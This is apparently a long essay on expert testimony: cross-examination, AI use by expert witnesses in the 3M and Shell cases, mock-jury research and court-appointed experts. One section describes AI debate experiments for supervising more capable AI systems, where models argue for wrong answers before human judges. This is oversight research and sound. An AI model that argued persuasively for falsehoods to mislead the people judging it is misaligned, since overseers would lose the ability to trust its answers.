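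Finally, he can ask what evidence would change her mind, for example whether she would give up her opinion if a study of 5,000 exposed workers found no extra nerve damage. If she says yes and such a study exists, he can produce it. If she says that no study could persuade her, her opinion fails the first Daubert factor, because nothing could prove it wrong. Trial lawyers have reason to avoid this question in front of a jury, since it invites a good witness to explain herself at length. The question is safer at the deposition, where a bad answer does little harm and the lawyer can choose afterwards what to use.

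### Questions about the person

Other questions concern the witness rather than her argument. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that an unpaid stranger had written the same report. The report would still lack air measurements, but questions about the toxicologist's fee would no longer apply.

Questions about bias still matter, especially when an opinion depends on judgement that nobody else can retrace, because the jury then has to rely on the person. They matter less when the expert's data and calculations are open to inspection. A pattern of clients is also hard to interpret. If the toxicologist has testified in 40 cases, 38 of them for injured workers, jurors cannot tell from the list whether the toxicologist is loyal to that side or was hired for views already held.

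Questions about an exam the expert failed thirty years ago, a bitter divorce or a mispronounced chemical can damage the expert's credibility but reveal almost nothing about the solvent. Judges can stop questions that merely harass or embarrass a witness, but they may allow many of them if the lawyer asks mildly.

### "0% at fault"

A 2026 trial over an explosion in Houston raised questions about both an expert's bias and his reasoning. In January 2020, propylene gas leaked from a hose at the Watson Grinding factory and exploded, killing three people and destroying about 200 homes. Residents sued 3M, claiming that it had failed to service the gas detection system properly. A few weeks before the trial, 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth, who had never testified as an expert, to say whether its technicians had met the expected standard of care. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert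 witness at trial* calls him Jason, while Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) and the AI Incident Database call him Josh.

The day before Autenrieth's deposition, the residents' lawyers received 14,000 pages of documents, which one person would need about 39 hours to look through at ten seconds a page. Will Moye, one of the lawyers, says that he scanned them with Claude, an AI model, and found a five-page "Citation Overlay" that listed the draft report's sources and showed that ChatGPT had helped to produce the draft. Autenrieth handed over his chat history during the deposition. Scarinci Hollenbeck puts it at about 350 pages, while CBS News reports 300 pages of prompts. He testified that AI had not written his report, then conceded moments later that it had helped with "formatting and everything else".

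According to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, the expert wanted ChatGPT's help with "an exceptional expert witness report" that would defend the work of 3M's technicians and "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He had also asked it what particular machines were, how they worked, and how to undermine an opposing witness. 3M dropped him from its witness list, but the residents' lawyers subpoenaed him and called him to testify. He told the jury he had done nothing wrong, "because I had an opinion already". His lawyer says he formed his opinions by reading the case files and used AI only for formatting, structure and drafting.

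That defence could be true. A person who has honestly concluded that 3M was blameless might ask for help in arguing it, and the "0%" prompt alone cannot show whether he reached that conclusion before or after the reading. His questions about the machines may be more telling, though they attracted less attention. An engineer who has to ask a chatbot how the equipment works may not know enough to judge the people who serviced it, whatever his motives. It is less certain how much of the report ChatGPT wrote, because the figures of more than 80 per cent and 90 per cent both come from the residents' side.

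The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30 per cent of the fault on 3M, which plans to appeal. Adam Lewis, another of the residents' lawyers, believes that Autenrieth's appearance affected the outcome, but earlier trials over the same explosion are a reason for caution. In November 2025, before the chats came to light, a jury put 49 per cent of the fault on 3M, according to a press release on EZ Newswire. In May 2026, another jury cleared the company completely (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). The plaintiffs and the evidence varied between trials, but 3M's share of the fault had already ranged from zero to 49 per cent, so the 30 per cent finding reveals very little about how the prompts affected the verdict.

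The case was in a Texas state court, and the judge never had to decide whether Autenrieth must produce his chats. In a federal case, Rule 26 would probably have kept the same instruction secret if one of 3M's lawyers had emailed it to him. That protection would not obviously cover an instruction he typed into a chatbot himself, because a chatbot is not the party's lawyer, although a draft the chatbot produced might still count as a protected draft.

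### The search prompts in the Shell case

A federal judge has considered part of this question. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell for allegedly failing to prepare an oil terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for severe weather and climate risks. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to testify about the history of climate research. Her team uploaded documents from Shell to OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private server and used it to pick out the relevant ones, according to Mondaq's *Magistrate Judge Orders Production Of AI Prompts Used By Expert Witness*. Her report disclosed the use of AI and listed search terms, but Shell also wanted the prompts and the model's answers.

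On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell, reasoning that an expert's method is open to discovery and that narrowing down the documents was part of Oreskes's method. CLF argued that the parties had agreed not to seek each other's expert notes, but Farrish found it far from clear that prompts were notes. CLF also said that Oreskes had used only search terms. Farrish doubted this because her assistant, Alexander Kaurov, had referred to prompts in a sworn declaration.

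Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as an order to produce the prompts. The ruling's text, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026), is a little narrower. CLF must revise its written answers to Shell. If a diligent search finds nothing more, CLF may say so in a signed statement, but it risks sanctions if that proves untrue. Little may be left to find, since Kaurov declared that he had not kept a complete log, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026).

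CLF objected that the magistrate judge had applied the broad relevance test instead of the shorter list of what an expert must disclose. Shell replied that AI gets no "special, unwritten discovery rules" (Kim, 2026, *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*). The district court put the order on hold on 3 June while it reviews the objection, according to ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. Scarinci Hollenbeck, writing after August, still described the order as stayed. The order does not decide whether Oreskes may testify.

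Shell has a reasonable argument that the search matters. A prompt asking for documents that show Shell knew of a danger would return different evidence from one asking for everything about flooding, and a historian who reads only what the first prompt returns may be misled without noticing. Checking a sample of the rejected documents can still miss many relevant ones. Suppose a filter keeps 2,000 of 100,000 documents, and someone reads 300 of the rejects at random and finds nothing relevant. He can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the rejects are relevant, but that could still be 980 documents. But Shell has all its own documents and can show the jury any important one that Oreskes missed, even if it never sees the prompts.

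Routine disclosure could also discourage experts from testing their own opinions. The National Law Review suggests that experts use AI to argue against their own reports. But if an expert must disclose a chatbot's ten best objections to her opinion, opposing counsel can use them in cross-examination, so she may decide it is safer not to ask.

### What cross-examination needs, and where it fails

The Houston lawyers got their answers for several reasons. Autenrieth was under oath, so a false denial could have led to a perjury charge. The lawyers had documents to check his answers against, and a subpoena brought him to court after 3M no longer wanted him there. They had prepared, and they could ask follow-up questions until he gave way. A judge could also order a witness to answer, or strike out an evasive speech. Lawyers achieve much less when they have a suspicion but no documents. In *Taction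 Technology v. Apple*, Apple argued that an expert must have used AI because her corrected report contained more em dashes, and the court called the evidence "unimpressive".

An oath deters lies about facts better than it deters insincere opinions. A prosecutor might prove that the toxicologist lied about reading a file, but could almost never prove that she did not believe her own conclusion. An experienced witness can also avoid a damaging answer without lying. If the lawyer asks whether the worker's dose was below the level that harmed the rats, she can say that it depends on what "dose" means and talk for three minutes about metabolism. The lawyer needs some knowledge of toxicology to recognise that she has not answered and bring her back to the question.

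Lawyers usually get that knowledge from their own expert, who reads the opponent's report and suggests questions. A party that can pay for 50 hours of this help will find more flaws than one that can pay for five, even if the two reports are equally bad. Jurors see one expert struggling and the other at ease, and may think the difference reflects the science rather than the parties' budgets. Software like Moye's may narrow the gap by making it cheap to search many documents, but a lawyer still has to know which discrepancy matters and how to question the expert about it.

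Cross-examination can also put a candid expert at a disadvantage. Suppose the toxicologist is 80 per cent sure that the solvent caused the damage, which is more than enough under the civil standard. When the manufacturer's lawyer questions her, she admits that she cannot rule out diabetes and that she might be wrong. The manufacturer's expert, asked the same questions, says that he is certain. He may sound more convincing, even though her answers are better science. The worker's lawyer can question her again afterwards and let her explain that 80 per cent is a strong conclusion in her field, but by then the jury has heard her admit that she could be mistaken. Experiments on whether jurors can tell an honest doubt from a weak case have had mixed results.

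## How juries and judges decide between disagreeing experts

The toxicologist who admits she could be wrong is at a disadvantage only if jurors mistake her doubt for a weak case. Psychologists have studied this concern by testing whether mock jurors believe sound expert evidence more than flawed evidence, an ability they call sensitivity. They distinguish it from general scepticism, in which jurors believe all expert evidence less.

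The two are easy to confuse, because either one makes jurors trust a bad expert less. Suppose some mock jurors hear the toxicologist describe a sound study and others hear her describe a flawed one. They rate from 0 to 100 how far they believe her. These invented ratings show what might happen when the other side challenges her:

| | Sound study | Flawed study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody challenges her | 70 | 65 | 5 |
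| The challenge makes jurors more sensitive | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| The challenge makes jurors generally sceptical | 45 | 40 | 5 |

When the study is flawed, her rating falls by 30 points if jurors become more sensitive and by 25 if they become generally sceptical. A researcher who tested only flawed evidence would count both challenges as successes. But generally sceptical jurors also lower her rating by 25 points when the study is sound, so they are no better at telling good evidence from bad than before. General scepticism also favours the manufacturer, because the worker has to prove her case. If jurors stop believing toxicologists altogether, the manufacturer wins whatever the solvent does to nerves.

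### Which flaws jurors notice

A rat study of the solvent could have several flaws. If the researchers find nerve damage in twenty of fifty exposed rats but have no control group of unexposed rats, nobody can tell how many would have fallen ill anyway. If the control rats are younger than the exposed ones, age is a confound because it could explain the difference. If the assistant who examines the rats knows which ones breathed the solvent and looks harder for damage in those, the study suffers from experimenter bias.

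In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias* (2008), McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a case summary in which an expert described a study. Some read about a sound study, and others read about one with a missing control group, a confound, or experimenter bias. According to Kovera's online summary of her research, jurors did not identify the confound or the experimenter bias without help. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) describes a similar experiment with 223 people and a simulated child abuse trial. Participants rated the sound study higher than the one with no control group, but no higher than those with a confound or experimenter bias.

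Jurors probably spot a missing control group more easily than a confound because people ask "compared with what?" in ordinary life. To spot a confound, a juror has to think of a rival explanation that nobody has mentioned.

Jurors are also better at recognising weak expert evidence when it is weak in many ways at once. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021), 456 people eligible for jury service judged a psychologist who said that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. In the stronger version, the psychologist was a Yale-educated specialist with 14 years' experience and a tested accuracy of at least 90 per cent. He had interviewed the man for 15 hours, and independent experts had checked his conclusion. In the weaker version, he had been a psychotherapist for two years and had interviewed the man for half an hour, and a law enforcement official working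 on the case had checked his opinion. Participants found the weaker evidence less persuasive. They also found an arrogant, unfriendly expert less persuasive whether his evidence was strong or weak, although his manner did not necessarily change the sentence they chose.

This shows that lay people can recognise quality, but the test was easy. Opposing experts in a real trial seldom differ so much, because both sides try to hire someone respectable. Jurors may miss a smaller gap, or notice it without changing their decision. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 students watched a five-minute video of either a more or a less knowledgeable expert. They rated the more knowledgeable expert higher for knowledge, at about 40 out of 50 compared with 36, but liked the less knowledgeable one better. The difference in knowledge did not significantly change how far they agreed with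 the expert or which sentence they favoured.

*The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports that people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect those ratings.

Younan and Martire's results are somewhat reassuring for the candid toxicologist. Participants' sentencing decisions depended partly on how clear and cautious they thought the expert's opinion was, so admitting doubt need not count against an expert. But Martire (2023), in *In What Way Are You Qualified?*, lists the certainty of experts' conclusions among the things that lay people judge badly. She uses the example of the comedy *My Cousin Vinny*, in which an unemployed hairdresser who grew up around mechanics wins a murder trial with her testimony about tyre marks.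 When asked whether this is her opinion, the hairdresser says, "It's a fact." The screenwriter evidently expected audiences to find that convincing. The hairdresser explains her good reasons for her conclusion, but an expert without good reasons can sound just as certain.

### The hired-gun effect

Jurors who cannot evaluate scientific testimony may be swayed by the expert's fee. The best-known experiments on this are in Cooper and Neuhaus's *Hired Gun Effect* (2000). In the first of three, mock jurors heard complex scientific testimony in a civil case, and the researchers varied the expert's credentials and fee. Vierling, in *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom* (2003), explains that the jurors favoured the plaintiff in every version except the one in which the plaintiff's expert had both excellent credentials and a very large fee. They found this expert annoying as well as unconvincing.

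The next experiment kept the expert's credentials high and varied the fee and how often the expert had testified before. Jurors turned against the expert who was both highly paid and often in court. In the last experiment, some jurors heard an easy version of the testimony and others heard a difficult one. High pay and frequent testimony together hurt the expert only when jurors found the testimony hard to follow.

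So the experts most at risk are expensive, distinguished and explain things poorly. This is a problem for a party with a difficult case, because the specialists who best understand the science may also charge the most.

Later research may have weakened the case for a simple link between an expert's pay and whether jurors believe him. JD Supra's *Experts Shoot Back at Hired Gun* reports that a 2021 study by Cunius found no direct correlation between an expert's pay and credibility. Some jurors also reject pay as a reason during deliberation. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, recorded mock jurors deliberating about two paid experts. Of 1,642 comments about the experts, 31 used an expert's pay as a reason to believe or doubt him, while 27 dismissed it. One juror pointed out that both experts were being paid.

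### Whether cross-examination makes jurors more sensitive

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination to protect jurors from weak evidence that judges had admitted. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert tested this in 1999 by varying the quality of the expert's research in a sexual harassment case. According to Kovera's summary, cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in the research.

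Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera tried again in 2019 with different flaws. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes two experiments about a psychologist who had measured someone's intelligence. In one version, she used a highly reliable test without knowing what result to expect. In another, she used the same test but expected a particular result, which could have influenced how she gave or scored the test. In the third, she had no expectation but used an unreliable test, on which the same person might score quite differently on another day.

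The 111 judges who read the case were as willing to admit the testimony with the flaws as without them. The 95 lawyers rated the unreliable test lower but missed the danger of the psychologist's expectations. Neither flaw affected whether they would ask the judge to exclude her. A lawyer who hasn't noticed a flaw cannot expose it in cross-examination.

In the other experiment, 192 mock jurors heard a lawyer cross-examine the psychologist about possible flaws in her testing. She said how reliable the test was. In versions of the trial where she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes, she also conceded that the result might be invalid for that reason. Jurors who heard these answers were still no better at telling good testing from bad. The researchers divided the jurors among at least six versions of the trial, so they could have missed a modest benefit,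 but such a plain concession should have had more than a modest effect.

Chorn and Kovera mention two other experiments in which cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group. Cross-examination may therefore help mainly with flaws that jurors could almost have found themselves, rather than those for which they most need help.

Jurors may also think the judge has already checked the science. Chorn and Kovera cite evidence that people criticise a study less when they encounter it in a trial than when they read about it elsewhere. If a judge admits doubtful testimony expecting cross-examination to expose its weaknesses, and jurors trust the judge's screening, neither has tested the evidence properly.

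### What an opposing expert adds

The manufacturer's toxicologist has advantages over its lawyer. She can explain a flaw in her own words, and jurors may accept that she understands the subject. But she is also a second paid expert, and her testimony gives jurors another opinion to weigh.

Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors the transcript of a criminal trial. The defence called an expert whose research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution either called no expert, called one who disagreed without discussing the research methods, or called one who explained what was wrong with them. If opposing experts make jurors more sensitive to flaws in research, the expert who explained the problems should have hurt the defence expert most when his research was flawed.

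Instead, the jurors became more sceptical of expert testimony in general. They convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods and whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. A defence expert with sound research therefore lost support because the prosecution's expert had contradicted him, even if the contradiction had no substance.

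Here general scepticism helped the party with the burden of proof. The defence had used its expert to raise doubt, and when jurors stopped listening to experts, they went back to the rest of the prosecution's case. In the solvent case the same scepticism would help the manufacturer, because the worker needs her toxicologist to prove causation. A lawyer can work out in advance which party gains if jurors ignore all the experts, and that party has a reason to hire an opposing expert, even one who has little to say.

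Levett and Kovera looked for the cause in a second paper in 2009. According to Kovera's summary, opposing experts seem to make jurors think that experts are hired guns and that if two of them disagree, scientists in general have not reached a consensus. Both beliefs are sometimes reasonable, but every American trial with opposing experts has two paid experts who disagree, so jurors will have the same grounds for these beliefs whether the field is split or almost unanimous.

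An opposing expert can be more persuasive when he has new evidence. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave about 1,700 people eligible for jury service a case in which a prosecution expert had matched the defendant's fingerprint. One defence expert explained that fingerprint examiners can make mistakes. Two others had examined the print themselves, and one thought it unsuitable for comparison while the other said it was not the defendant's. All three weakened the prosecution's evidence, but the two who had examined the print weakened it most.

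"Battling to a Draw" found that a defence expert's rebuttal often cancelled out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. That is welcome if the prosecution's match was wrong, but if it was right, the rebuttal has led jurors to discount good evidence. Jurors who merely believe both experts less cannot tell which has happened.

Juries have made both errors in real cases. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* discusses Stephan Cowans, whom a jury convicted after an examiner wrongly identified a print as his. Cowans later said that as a juror he would have voted to convict himself. The paper also describes innocent people whom juries convicted despite fingerprint evidence in their favour. These cases show that teaching jurors to distrust fingerprint examiners would help some innocent defendants and harm others. They don't show how often juries misjudge fingerprint evidence, because exonerations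 are not a random sample of trials.

### What jurors do when they can talk

Many experiments end before the jurors deliberate. Salerno and colleagues let jurors deliberate in one of the experiments closest to an ordinary dispute between experts. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six, each with three people who enjoyed thinking hard and three who did not.

The students listened to a trial about a worker who blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. One side's expert had done a rat study with a control group and realistic doses, and had published it after peer review. The other side's expert had reached the opposite conclusion in an unpublished study with no control group and less realistic doses. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the researchers swapped the studies between the sides so that neither party always had the better one.

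Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their qualifications, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. The jurors rated each expert's credibility on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating:

| What jurors heard in cross-examination | When they rated | Better study | Weaker study | Difference |
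|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the experts only | Before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Attacks on the experts only | After deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Attacks on the experts and on the weaker study | Before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Attacks on the experts and on the weaker study | After deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Before deliberating, jurors who had heard a lawyer explain the weaker study's flaws rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards, they rated the better expert 1.55 points higher, because that expert's rating had risen and the other's had fallen. This shows sensitivity to the quality of the evidence, since general scepticism would have lowered both ratings. Deliberation helped much less when jurors had heard only about credentials and money. In those juries, students who disliked hard thinking may have moved towards the wrong verdict,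 though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

So a good cross-examination may work by giving the more attentive jurors something to explain to the others. If so, experiments that question each juror alone right after the testimony will underestimate its effect.

The verdicts were less encouraging, as only 13 of the 32 juries agreed unanimously on the one that fitted the better study. About a fifth ran out of time after half an hour, so the other twelve or thirteen must have agreed on the verdict that fitted the worse study. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual verdicts after deliberation, which on average clearly favoured the better study. But even if the individual verdicts are the more accurate measure, juries did not reliably reach the right result when a lawyer had pointed out a clear difference in quality.

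Eighty per cent of what the juries said about the experts concerned the content of the testimony, and only 14 per cent concerned credentials, pay, manner and the like, so gossip about the witnesses does not explain why juries failed. In fact, juries that spent a larger share of their time on such personal matters were more likely to choose the better study. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who already favoured the better expert won over the others by adding a remark about, say, the opposing expert's record of testifying for companies. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 32 juries and the confidence interval for the main result just includes zero. If Salerno and colleagues are right, some juries reached the better verdict for a reason unrelated to the science, which Brewer would call luck.

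### Why studies of real jurors look more favourable

Researchers can't randomly give good studies to some real juries and bad ones to others, so they have to learn about real juries in other ways. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* lists several, including court archives, interviews after the trial, surveys of judges and lawyers, and direct observation of deliberations.

Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials for *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003). The jurors had considered both the witness and the content of the testimony, rather than simply siding with the more impressive CV. Arizona courts gave Shari Diamond and colleagues rare permission to film 50 civil juries as they deliberated. Jurors there may also send written questions to witnesses during the trial, and many of their questions to experts were attempts to understand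 or check the substance of the evidence.

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the trials, and they disagreed no more often when the judge thought the evidence was hard to understand. If difficult evidence had confused jurors but not judges, there should have been more disagreement in those trials.

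Mock trials leave out a lot that could help jurors. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, a study that used short written cases, found that the quality of research had no effect on judgements of guilt. It warns against concluding that quality is irrelevant in court, because the participants faced no consequences, did not deliberate, heard no opposing arguments and had no other evidence to weigh the research against. A real juror may also have days to think about an expert's answer, and can compare it with what other witnesses said, such as a factory manager or a worker's doctor.

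But the two kinds of research also measure different things. Interviews and recordings can show whether jurors take the evidence seriously, but usually not whether they believed the right expert, because nobody knows for certain which expert was right. Salerno and colleagues' juries spent most of their time on the content of the testimony, so they would have looked good by the standards of the Arizona recordings, yet fewer than half reached the verdict that fitted the better study. Jurors can therefore be conscientious, as the field studies suggest, and still be poor at spotting a confound, as the experiments suggest.

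Juries' agreement with judges is reassuring only if the judges were right. Chorn and Kovera's judges missed the same flaws as their jurors, so judges and juries can agree because they made the same mistake. Much less research covers how judges weigh experts when they decide the facts themselves. For now, the safest assumption is that judges without scientific training have many of the same difficulties as juries, though judges have more time and must usually explain their reasons.

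### Two AI advocates and a lay judge

Computer scientists have built a laboratory version of Hand's problem to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, two systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed person decides between them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the story debated each question, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for instance by having each one draft several arguments and submit the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more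 accurate, which suggests that the added skill helped the debater defending the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

This result is far better than most mock juries have produced, and the rules of the debate help explain it. Debaters could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations, so they could leave things out but could not invent a passage without the judge noticing. Milgrom and Roberts showed that opposing parties can inform even a naive judge under similar conditions. Both debaters had also read the same text and were about equally skilled, whereas the worker and the manufacturer may have very different budgets.

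Debate helps less when it gives the judge no new information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as judges across a wider range of tasks. The judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did clearly better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

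In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a harder subject than a story they had never read and had no stake in. Some of the judges held mainstream views on the disease and others were sceptical of those views. Debate between two AI advisers made their judgements about 10 per cent more accurate overall than advice from one. Judges with mainstream views gained 15.2 per cent, while sceptical judges gained 4.7 per cent. Opposing arguments can thus move people who start out wrong, but may do less for those who most need correcting.

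All these experiments use questions with known answers, even the COVID claims, which were controversial among the public. The researchers can therefore mark each judgement right or wrong the same day and ask as many questions as they like. They need many, because it takes about 200 questions to distinguish a procedure that is right 60 per cent of the time from a coin toss.

A forecast has no answer key until the date arrives. For short forecasts, researchers can wait. They could have two advocates argue about whether an AI model will pass a certain test within six months, repeat this for a few hundred such questions, and see whether the debates improved the judges' forecasts. Nobody seems likely to do the same for extinction. If one expert puts the risk this century at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, even a century without an extinction would hardly settle the argument. Survival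 has a probability of 0.9 on the first expert's view and 0.999 on the second's:

0.9 ÷ 0.999 = 0.90

A judge who started at even odds between the two experts would still give the more worried one a 47 per cent chance of being right.

Good results from debates about stories therefore support a limited use of debate on AI risk. Two advocates could help a legislator find out what a safety test measured or whether a quotation from a company's report is fair, because there is a record to check. To rely on debate for the forecast itself, the legislator would have to assume that people who judge arguments well when the answer can be checked also do so when it can't.

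### When disagreement informs and when it misleads

Two opposing experts can leave a juror where she started. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the solvent caused the damage. The worker's toxicologist then makes an argument that she thinks is three times as likely to be available if the solvent caused the damage as if it did not. Her odds rise from even to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent. The manufacturer's toxicologist then makes an equally good argument the other way, which divides her odds by three and returns her to 50 per cent.

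Now suppose a lawyer gets the manufacturer's expert to admit that his study had no control group, and the juror understands why this matters. She then gives his argument no weight and stays at 75 per cent. She has learned from the disagreement because one side gave her a reason she could understand for trusting an argument less. Experts are most likely to inform a jury when they disagree about something it can check or understand, such as a medical record, a wrong assumption or a missing comparison. If they accept the same evidence but weigh it differently, their testimony is most likely to cancel out.

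When two experts cancel out, the juror keeps the view she started with, which is harmless if that view was sensible but a serious problem if she knows nothing about the field. In the imaginary profession where 95 per cent of toxicologists think the solvent is harmless, a juror who knew this would start far below 50 per cent confidence that the solvent is harmful, and two equally persuasive experts would leave her there. A juror who sees only the two experts may suppose that the profession is evenly divided and start near 50 per cent.

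People can misjudge how far experts agree even when they have the true figures. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing the statements on which economists mostly agreed from those on which they were split. A lawyer who proves that a profession splits 95 to 5 may therefore lose some of the benefit once the other side's expert testifies.

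The same thing can happen at a legislative hearing on AI. If a committee invites one scientist who expects a catastrophe and one who dismisses the idea, its members can learn the best arguments for each view without learning how many researchers hold either one, or how many hold views in between that would make less interesting testimony.

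## Court-appointed, joint and blinded experts

When each side calls one expert, jurors may be unable to tell whether the profession is evenly split or nearly unanimous. Courts and scholars have tried to address this by changing who picks the expert or how opposing experts testify.

| Procedure | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who may question the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge | Usually the parties, in shares the judge sets | Both sides, before and during the trial |
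| Single joint expert | Both sides together, or the court if they cannot agree | Both sides | Both sides, usually in writing |
| Concurrent evidence | Each side chooses its own | Each side pays its own | The judge, the lawyers and the other experts |
| Blinded expert | An intermediary, from one side's list of requirements | That side | The opposing lawyer, as with any party expert |

### Experts the judge appoints

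Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert, at a party's request or on her own initiative. In the solvent case, a court-appointed toxicologist would have to tell both sides his findings. Either side could question him at a deposition, call him at trial and cross-examine him, and both could still call their own toxicologists.

The judge also decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. This may matter a good deal, because jurors could take the appointment as a sign that the expert is right. The drafters' notes to *Rule 706* mention this worry, but also express the hope that the mere possibility of an appointment will restrain party experts and the lawyers who hire them.

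The threat is weak because judges rarely carry it out. For *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed every active federal trial judge on behalf of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. Only about a fifth of those who replied had ever appointed an expert, and many of these had done so just once. Cecil later told CancerNetwork (*Judges Urged Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*) that he and his colleagues had found more articles calling for such appointments than actual appointments.

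According to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of the survey (1993), much of the judges' unease came from the difficulty of fitting a neutral witness into a system that relies on the parties to present the evidence. Practical obstacles also arise when a judge doesn't realize she needs help until shortly before trial, or when one side can't afford its share of the expert's fee.

Little seems to have changed since the survey. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, wrote that American courts almost never appoint experts. Sidak (2013), who had served as a judge's appointed economist in a patent case, called the practice rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. These are impressions rather than counts, though they agree with the survey.

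### The breast implant panel

The best-documented use of Rule 706 came in the 1990s, when tens of thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants. Many claimed that the gel had caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama managed the federal cases before trial, more than 27,000 of them by October 1999. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) describe how the rule was used in *Neutral Science Panels*, written for the Federal Judicial Center and based on hearings they attended and interviews with participants.

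Each side supported a neutral panel when it expected to benefit. A manufacturer suggested one in 1994, but Pointer thought it would be expensive and that new research would soon make its findings outdated. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began looking for their own experts. The women's lawyers feared that these local panels would lead judges to exclude their witnesses, so they asked Pointer for a national one. One of them called it "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". The manufacturers then objected, and Pointer wondered in a footnote whether they secretly wanted the panel, like Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs not to be thrown into the briar patch because he wants to go there.

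Pointer left the search to a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with a law degree and three doctors. Over six months they called hundreds of scientists. They wanted active researchers, preferably full professors, and they ruled out anyone who had studied breast implants or taken a public position on them. They spent about half their time looking for conflicts of interest. One candidate said by phone that he had none, then refused to sign a form confirming it. Six months earlier he had testified for a manufacturer for a five-figure fee.

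Pointer appointed four scientists, each of whom had declined at least once: Betty Diamond, an immunologist; Barbara Hulka, an epidemiologist; Nancy Kerkvliet, a toxicologist; and Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist, or specialist in diseases of the joints and connective tissue. None had done research on silicone, which made them easier to defend as neutral but left out the people who knew most about the question.

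Pointer asked the panel how far existing research gave a reliable and reasonable scientific basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen disease. He wanted separate answers for recognised connective tissue diseases, unusual forms of them and problems with the immune system, and he asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree. The panel was to apply the usual standard of proof in its own fields, which one of the women's lawyers thought was a mistake. A scientist who finds the evidence inconclusive may still think a link is slightly more likely than not, which would be enough for a civil court.

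The parties sent the panel more than 35 feet of paper before Pointer made each side list the forty articles that mattered most for each expert. In November 1998 the four scientists reported no scientific basis for the claim that implants cause these diseases. Hulka found "no association" between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. Kerkvliet concluded that most animal evidence also suggested no link. Diamond thought many of the studies were badly designed, but saw no sign in them that silicone had disturbed the women's immune systems. Tugwell noted that many of the complaints the women reported are common in people without implants.

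The scientists then had to testify, which surprised several of them, although Pointer's orders had said they would. The women's lawyers asked for the scientists' notes, including scribbles in the margins of articles. Pointer refused to treat such notes as confidential, though he limited what had to be handed over. In April 1999 both sides questioned the scientists on video for eight days, so that courts around the country could play the recordings at trial.

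### Tugwell's ties to the manufacturers

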